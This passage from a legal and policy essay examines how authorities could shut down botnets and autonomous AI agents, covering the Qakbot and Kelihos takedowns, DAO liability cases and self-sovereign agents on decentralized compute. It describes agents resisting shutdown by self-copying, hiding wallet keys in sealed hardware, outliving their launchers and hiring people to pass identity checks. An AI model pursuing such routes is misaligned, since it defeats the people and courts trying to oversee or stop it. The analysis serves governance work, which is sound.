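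Daskal writes that remote searches resemble both a police raid abroad, which international law forbids, and spying from a distance, which it does not clearly forbid. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential account of the law by a group of international experts, treats a search as domestic if the data is meant to be accessible from the searching state. Data on a personal computer in another country usually fails that test. Daskal analyzes only the copying of data and notes that changing or deleting it raises further concerns, which matter here because removing Qakbot changed the machines.

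Which computer sent the first message seems a poor test of whether one state has acted in another. The FBI has a decent argument that it did not act abroad, because the infected computers contacted its server for instructions and it never had to seek out a particular machine in, say, Brazil. But the owners had not chosen to make contact, and the FBI knew what its file would do when it arrived.

An operation against Emotet divided the work differently. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application* (Newman), an FBI agent reports that a foreign police force replaced a file on an Emotet server in its own territory with one that law enforcement had written. Under this arrangement, each police force had clear authority over the servers it acted on, though the file could still reach victims' computers outside that force's territory.

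Ghappour, in *Searching Places Unknown*, calls police hacking of anonymous suspects "a looming flashpoint between criminal procedure and international law". Investigators who do not know where their target computers are will inevitably hack some abroad. *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web*, a reply to Ghappour, lists the dangers he sees, including offending other governments and exposing American officials to prosecution in foreign courts.

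No government seems to have protested publicly about Qakbot. Wilde and Landi find that states broadly agree that a cross-border intrusion can violate sovereignty, but also that there are often valid reasons for one. They add that silence can gradually turn a practice into customary law. *Seizing the Means of Disruption* (2022) finds that botnets have exposed weaknesses in the international law of cyberspace, because most attacks fall far short of causing physical harm.

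The United States might regret such a custom. If it may delete software it considers malicious from computers in Russia, Russia can claim the same right over computers in Chicago, and the two governments would disagree about what counts as malicious. Daskal proposes a compromise in which police seek consent when they know which country a device is in and can reasonably ask, unless asking would jeopardize the investigation. Australia's law on access to data takes a similar approach.

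### How an AI agent differs from Qakbot

| | Qakbot | AI agent | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A small program that ran on ordinary computers | A capable model usually needs expensive processors | Authorities |
| Running costs | Victims supplied the machines and electricity | Somebody has to pay for the processors or do without them | Authorities |
| Direction | Needed orders from the operators' servers | Can choose its own next steps toward a goal | Operator |
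| Response to commands | Carried out any command sent with the right keys | May ignore or misread an unexpected command | Mostly the operator |

The size of large models is the authorities' biggest advantage. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes up a terabyte, so an attacker would need at least 63 home computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each to hold a single copy, even if the model could use all of that memory. Each token would have to pass through all 63 computers in turn. If each transfer took 50 milliseconds, one token would take about three seconds. A fraudulent telephone call of 10,000 tokens, the figure used earlier for the invented bank fraud, would take almost nine hours.

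Models small enough for one home computer avoid this problem but are less capable. An attacker could also put only the controlling software on hijacked computers and keep the model somewhere else. The machine running the model would then be much like Qakbot's top server, because every copy of the software would depend on it. If an ordinary compute provider owned that machine, it could switch the machine off without the police having to hack anything.

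An agent's ability to plan helps the operator more. Cutting Qakbot off from its operators stopped them from using it to install anything new, but an agent that already had its goal and a working model could carry on without hearing from its operator again. The police also could not count on an agent to respond to a command the way Qakbot did, although text that an agent reads can sometimes mislead it, and investigators might exploit that. Someone who controls the machine can still stop the agent by ending the program.

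Authorities can disrupt a botnet even if it has no central server. In Kelihos, a botnet of tens of thousands of computers, the infected machines passed instructions to one another. The FBI introduced new routing information into the network, which made the machines communicate only with a dead-end FBI server. This method depended on the machines sharing information. If copies of an agent never communicated, the authorities would have to find each one separately.

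The American warrant provision used for Qakbot would not cover some agents. It would not apply to the servers in the invented bank fraud, even if they were in the United States, because the operator rents them and has not damaged them. The FBI could instead get an ordinary warrant for a server in a known district, or use the provision on hidden locations if it could not find the server.

### The warnings of September 2026

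Agents on hijacked machines became a public worry after the Hugging Face break-in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similarly bad behavior might seize control of the whole internet through "a persistent botnet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He used this warning to argue for slowing AI development.

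Many security experts thought Anthropic's CEO had overstated the threat. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched". Numa Dhamani of iVerify pointed out that the internet is made up of many networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover nearly impossible. Others defended a weaker version of the warning. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that swarms could already do billions of dollars in damage, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect.

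The weaker version is more relevant to enforcement, because a botnet can overwhelm the police without taking over the internet. Qakbot's 700,000 computers were a tiny fraction of those connected to the internet.

Some critics also disputed what the Hugging Face incident had shown. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also advises OpenAI on risk, attributed it to negligence rather than an exceptionally capable AI going rogue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. If he is right, the model itself is somewhat less worrying, but a negligent company can also release a swarm.

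A server with eight processors can hold a trillion-parameter model, so far more places could host a capable agent than John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, suggests. He called it "completely unrealistic" that today's best models could keep reappearing on new systems, saying they need massive data centers to run. He may be right about the largest models and enormous swarms.

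Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, worries about an agent that moves from its developer's machines to a cloud company's. He thinks nobody could then turn it off, because either the agent itself would be paying for the service or the customer paying for it would not know the agent was there. The cloud company could still do so if it discovered the agent.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued on the skeptics' side that ordinary botnets cost little to keep going, while a swarm of agents needs a model and computing power. A company that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and cut off the attacker. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids that company but still has to pay for computing. Lee told Sabin that, in either case, these needs give defenders a clear means of control that they have never had over a botnet.

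Attackers have already begun to evade the first kind of control. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, reported that some malicious users had switched to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. The remaining control is the cost of computing, which is a weak restraint on a successful gang. One victim of a ransomware attack that began with Qakbot paid about $3 million in 2023, enough to rent the eight-processor server for 14 years.

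## Agents that pay their own way on decentralized networks

If an agent controlled a few million dollars of its own, it could keep renting servers after its operator had died, gone to prison or lost interest. Researchers call such systems sovereign or self-sovereign agents. They are the hardest case for enforcement because there may be no operator left to find, and some researchers argue that ordinary law cannot reach them. Nobody seems to have built a fully sovereign agent, and the best-known examples depend on people more than advertised.

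### What a sovereign agent needs

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends what it needs to keep running without anyone's ongoing participation. The agent has to earn at least as much as it spends on computing, tools and transaction fees. Computing alone would cost $576 a day for the eight-processor server in the earlier examples.

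In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no agent had fully achieved this. They cited a test in which leading agents completed only about 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since that test, so earning money legally is probably a smaller obstacle now, and a criminal agent may not need a freelancer's skills.

The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) found that self-funding agents were among the rarest systems combining AI with blockchains. Most of the other systems advise people or act within limits people set.

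*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the belief that a wallet makes an agent independent as a common misconception. A wallet only lets the agent pay without asking for approval each time, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still shut them down.

Decentralized computing markets and sealed hardware make legal enforcement against AI agents harder. In these markets, many separate owners rent out their processors, and shared software matches them with customers and handles payment in cryptocurrency. Sealed hardware, or a "trusted execution environment", is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. If the keys to an agent's cryptocurrency wallet exist only there, even the person who launched the agent may be unable to take its money.

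### Who could still step in at each layer?

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) divides the technology such an agent runs on into six layers. It emphasizes what keeps the people at each layer from stopping the agent, but most of them could still do something.

| Layer | Who could act | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and data centers | Their owners, under national law | Cutting a cable affects everyone who uses it, and traffic can take another route |
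| Internet connections | Internet providers, by blocking an address | Encryption hides what the traffic is for |
| Blockchain | A large majority of the people who validate transactions | They would have to agree |
| Computing market | The machine's owner, or whoever maintains the market's software | The owner may not know which job belongs to the agent |
| Sealed hardware | The chip's maker, by no longer vouching for it | The maker cannot look inside from a distance |
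| The agent itself | Anyone who kept a key or an off switch | There may be nobody |

Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" to mean how strongly these systems resist one party's attempt to interfere with them or shut them down. An agent on an ordinary cloud service has low hardness, however capable its model is, because the provider can close the account. The same agent would have high hardness if it kept its keys in sealed hardware and rented machines through a decentralized market.

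The concept is useful, but it can make an agent seem harder to shut down than it is. Sealed hardware keeps a program secret and protects it from tampering, but does not keep it running. Allen and colleagues attribute that reliability to blockchains, which keep working when individual computers fail. A large language model needs far too much computation to run on a blockchain like Ethereum, so it has to run on processors that somebody owns and can unplug. Authorities may therefore be able to interrupt the model quite easily, even if the agent's money is very hard to seize.

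In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from several widely used kinds of sealed hardware. Police who seized the right machine might be able to do the same.

Hu and Rong use the term "diffused accountability" to describe how responsibility spreads across the layers until nobody clearly bears it. A cable company has good reason to deny responsibility for what its customers send, and the owner of a machine with sealed hardware cannot see what it is running, so each can blame someone else.

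This is a serious problem for a victim who wants compensation. It matters less to a court that only wants to stop the agent, because courts can sometimes give orders to people who have done nothing wrong, as one did to Google in the Equustek case. A court could likewise order a machine's blameless owner to switch off a job.

### How independent are the existing agents?

The main example in these papers is Spore.fun. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a decentralized computing company, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issues a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, and uses the proceeds to pay for computing. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can create offspring with slightly different settings. If the coin doesn't reach that value in time, the agent has to shut itself down.

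*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the developers of these agents had a "kill switch" they could use on any agent at will. In a later paper, *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong write that even the original developers cannot terminate the agents. The earlier account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with two of the project's core developers and describes how they intervened.

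Automated traders bought new coins as soon as they appeared, which ruined the offspring's chances of succeeding. The developers changed the launch procedure twice to stop this. The agents also needed accounts on X, which could suspend them and required a verified phone number for automated access. All of the agents' income came from people who bought the coins. The agents produced thirteen offspring over four generations, but by May 18, 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

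The host is easy to identify too. Phala advertises on its website that its own servers run the agents.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey created, became famous after it persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to send it $50,000 in bitcoin. Supporters then launched a coin associated with it, whose total value briefly reached $1 billion. The chatbot depended on its X account, and Ayrey reportedly approved its posts. A regulator with a complaint about the chatbot or the coin could easily have found someone to question.

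### Ooki DAO, served through a chat box

American courts have already dealt with a defendant, Ooki DAO, that had no address or legal form. It was a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), an online group whose members use tokens to vote on how to run shared software. Ooki DAO's software let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. According to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*, a company called bZeroX ran the software on Ethereum from 2019 to 2021, and the company's founders then handed control to the DAO.

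The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the group in September 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. The group had no office where the CFTC could deliver the papers, so the agency submitted them through the help chat box on the group's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Industry organizations objected, but Judge William Orrick accepted this method, partly because members had discussed the lawsuit in the forum. He also told the CFTC to serve the two founders, who held tokens.

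The CFTC won by default on June 8, 2023, because nobody defended the case. Orrick held that the group was a "person" under commodities trading law and could therefore be liable. The CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542, permanent trading bans and an order to shut down the website.

There is no public sign that Ooki DAO paid. GRIP's *Questions linger as 'precedent setting' lawsuit orders Ooki DAO shut down* asked how anyone could force it to pay. The CFTC had more success with the founders, who agreed to pay $250,000 in a related settlement. The CFTC also found them liable, as members, for debts arising from the group's violations.

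The order to close the website was easier to enforce because it also covered US companies that provided the site's hosting or domain names, as The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) reports. Those companies could take the site offline but could not remove the trading programs from Ethereum. People with the right software might still have used the programs, though most customers would probably have given up.

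### The investors in Lido DAO

The Ooki ruling is a fairly weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. The defendants did contest the case against Lido DAO, which runs a service that pools people's ether to earn rewards from the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and sued the DAO and four of its investors for selling unregistered securities.

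In June 2024, the court accepted that Samuels had properly served Lido DAO through public postings, according to CoinGape. Members then voted on appointing someone to respond to the lawsuit, and a company called Dolphin CL appeared in court.

On November 18, 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the defense's argument that Lido was just software and could not be sued. According to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), he held that Samuels had adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership under California law and that three of its investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were partners. Partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts, so a claimant who wins can collect from the richest one. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) explains that the court relied mainly on the claim that the investors had "meaningfully participated" in running Lido.

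The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* overstates the ruling. It reports that all four investors "were found to have acted as general partners", but Chhabria dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures and decided only that the claims against the other three could proceed. No judgment against those three appears to have followed, so the case has not yet shown that victims can collect.

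A 2023 ruling may be closer to a case about a harmful agent. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* notes that another California court let a claim proceed on the same partnership theory against bZx DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Users who had lost money to a hacker sued the members for negligence, which does not require proof that anyone intended the harm.

Some agents have similar groups around them, such as Spore.fun's supporters, who could vote on proposals for the agents' "DNA", the settings that shape their behavior. A court that followed the Lido ruling might treat active voters as partners if they ran the project together for profit. People who only traded the coins would be more like Robot Ventures. If nobody helped run an agent, there would be no partners to sue.

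### Are such agents beyond the law?

The most developed version of this argument comes from Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* They call the absence of anyone responsible the "accountability gap", and the inability of a known person to stop the agent the "incapacitation gap". Together with their account of the layers, this suggests an argument with four premises:

1. The law controls behavior by addressing somebody who can understand an order and obey it.
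2. A sovereign agent may have nobody identifiable behind it.
3. Even if someone is identifiable, that person may be unable to stop the agent.
4. The people who host the agent or maintain its networks cannot stop it either.

If all four are true, a court can do nothing about the agent.

The first premise is mostly right, although police who seize a server do not need anyone's obedience.

The second describes something possible but not yet typical. The people who launched Spore.fun and Truth Terminal did so publicly, but others could launch agents anonymously, and a launcher can die. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) calls an agent in that position "feral": it may go on trading and hiring while nobody notices that its behavior has changed.

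An anonymous launcher who wants to profit is easier to find than one who doesn't. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their earnings, because developers have little reason to build an agent that keeps all its earnings. Investigators can trace those payments. This would not help them find someone who launched an agent as an experiment or to cause damage.

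The third premise is sometimes true. Hu and Rong point to Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that outlasted the prosecution of its developers. But Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum itself, while an AI agent needs expensive processors every day. Punishing someone who launches an agent may also deter others from launching one, although Hu and Rong argue that it fails to deter because the software keeps running.

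The fourth premise is the weakest. Machine owners may be unable to obey an order to remove all fraudulent agents, because they cannot see what sealed programs do, but they could end a particular job or switch off a particular machine if ordered to. Investigators may be able to identify the job or machine from payments, since an agent that pays for computing from its own wallet may leave a public record of whom it paid.

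Shutting down one machine would not necessarily stop the agent. Qu and colleagues point out that a self-copying agent survives if new copies start faster than others can shut down the old ones. For example, if authorities shut down five copies a day and the agent started ten, it would gain five copies a day. The outcome would depend on how much money the agent had and how many hosts cooperated.

The people who maintain a blockchain can also intervene, though they rarely do. In 2016, after a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum community adopted a new version of the network that moved the money out of the thief's reach. Some members refused and kept the old version running. A community is unlikely to change its network to stop one fraudulent agent, but it might do so to stop an agent that threatened the whole network.

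An agent could therefore be beyond the law in practice if its launcher was dead or anonymous, nobody profited from it, it had plenty of money, and enough of its hosts were in places that ignored foreign requests. Somebody could build such an agent, but these agents would be a much smaller group than all agents with wallets.

### Liability for launching an agent

The simplest remedy is to hold people responsible for what they release. Qu and colleagues would keep anyone liable who materially helps launch a self-sovereign agent or benefits from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. They also consider giving the agent a limited legal identity so courts could fine it and seize its funds, but they warn that full legal personality could shield the people behind it.

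Existing law may already provide a partial remedy. Chaffer and colleagues note that people who delegate work to an AI agent could be liable for choosing or supervising it negligently. Launching an agent that nobody can supervise would be hard to defend under that standard, at least if serious harm was foreseeable.

Liability works best against companies and well-known developers, who have something to lose. A launcher who dies or goes bankrupt cannot compensate anyone. Qu and colleagues suggest requiring the agent to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside in advance to pay for harm). This would protect victims even if the launcher disappeared. But criminals would not buy insurance, so victims of their agents would still need another source of compensation.

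### Duties on hosts and networks

A duty to act on notice would suit decentralized computing markets reasonably well. A host would have to end a job after receiving a court order that identified it, but would not have to inspect every job, which sealed hardware may make impossible. The law could also require the company or foundation that maintains the market's software to record which machine ran each job and which wallet paid for it.

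Qu and colleagues also propose watching for unusual patterns in how agents acquire computing power and adding obstacles for fully automated customers. These measures would catch some harmful agents early, but they would also burden lawful businesses whose software rents servers automatically, now a common practice.

Small hosts are a problem because someone who rents out one processor at home may not have a lawyer, read legal notices, or understand an order in another language. The duty should therefore fall mainly on whoever runs the matching software or sells access to it, if anyone does. An agent could still move to a market that ignored the rules, but it would probably have fewer machines to choose from there.

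Hu and Fangting similarly expect control to shift to the edges, where websites would delist agents and stablecoin issuers would freeze the agents' funds. They compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate.

### Rules built into the infrastructure

Hu and Rong prefer to write the rules into the networks themselves, so that forbidden actions fail rather than being punished later. They discuss two draft standards for Ethereum. ERC-8004 would create registers of agents' identities and reputations, and an agent outside them could not build a reputation there. Under ERC-8183, an agent would be paid for a job only after an evaluator confirmed the work.

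This could work among agents that want to do business with each other. But like China's register, the standards govern only agents that use them. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents might move to more permissive networks. An agent that defrauds people by telephone has little need for a good reputation among other agents.

Hu and Fangting test the idea with a fictional standard dated 2035, which requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. In their scenario, thieves bribe witnesses to declare living owners dead and then take over their agents. Later, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it and inherits itself through an invented human heir. Stricter checks would delay this, but each one brings back another institution that blockchains were meant to replace.

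Built-in rules also depend on the law. Hu and Rong accept that somebody has to persuade or compel chip makers, network developers and standards bodies to adopt them. Most of these are identifiable people and companies, so a government could regulate them directly. But their decisions could bind users in every country, hardly any of whom would have a vote.
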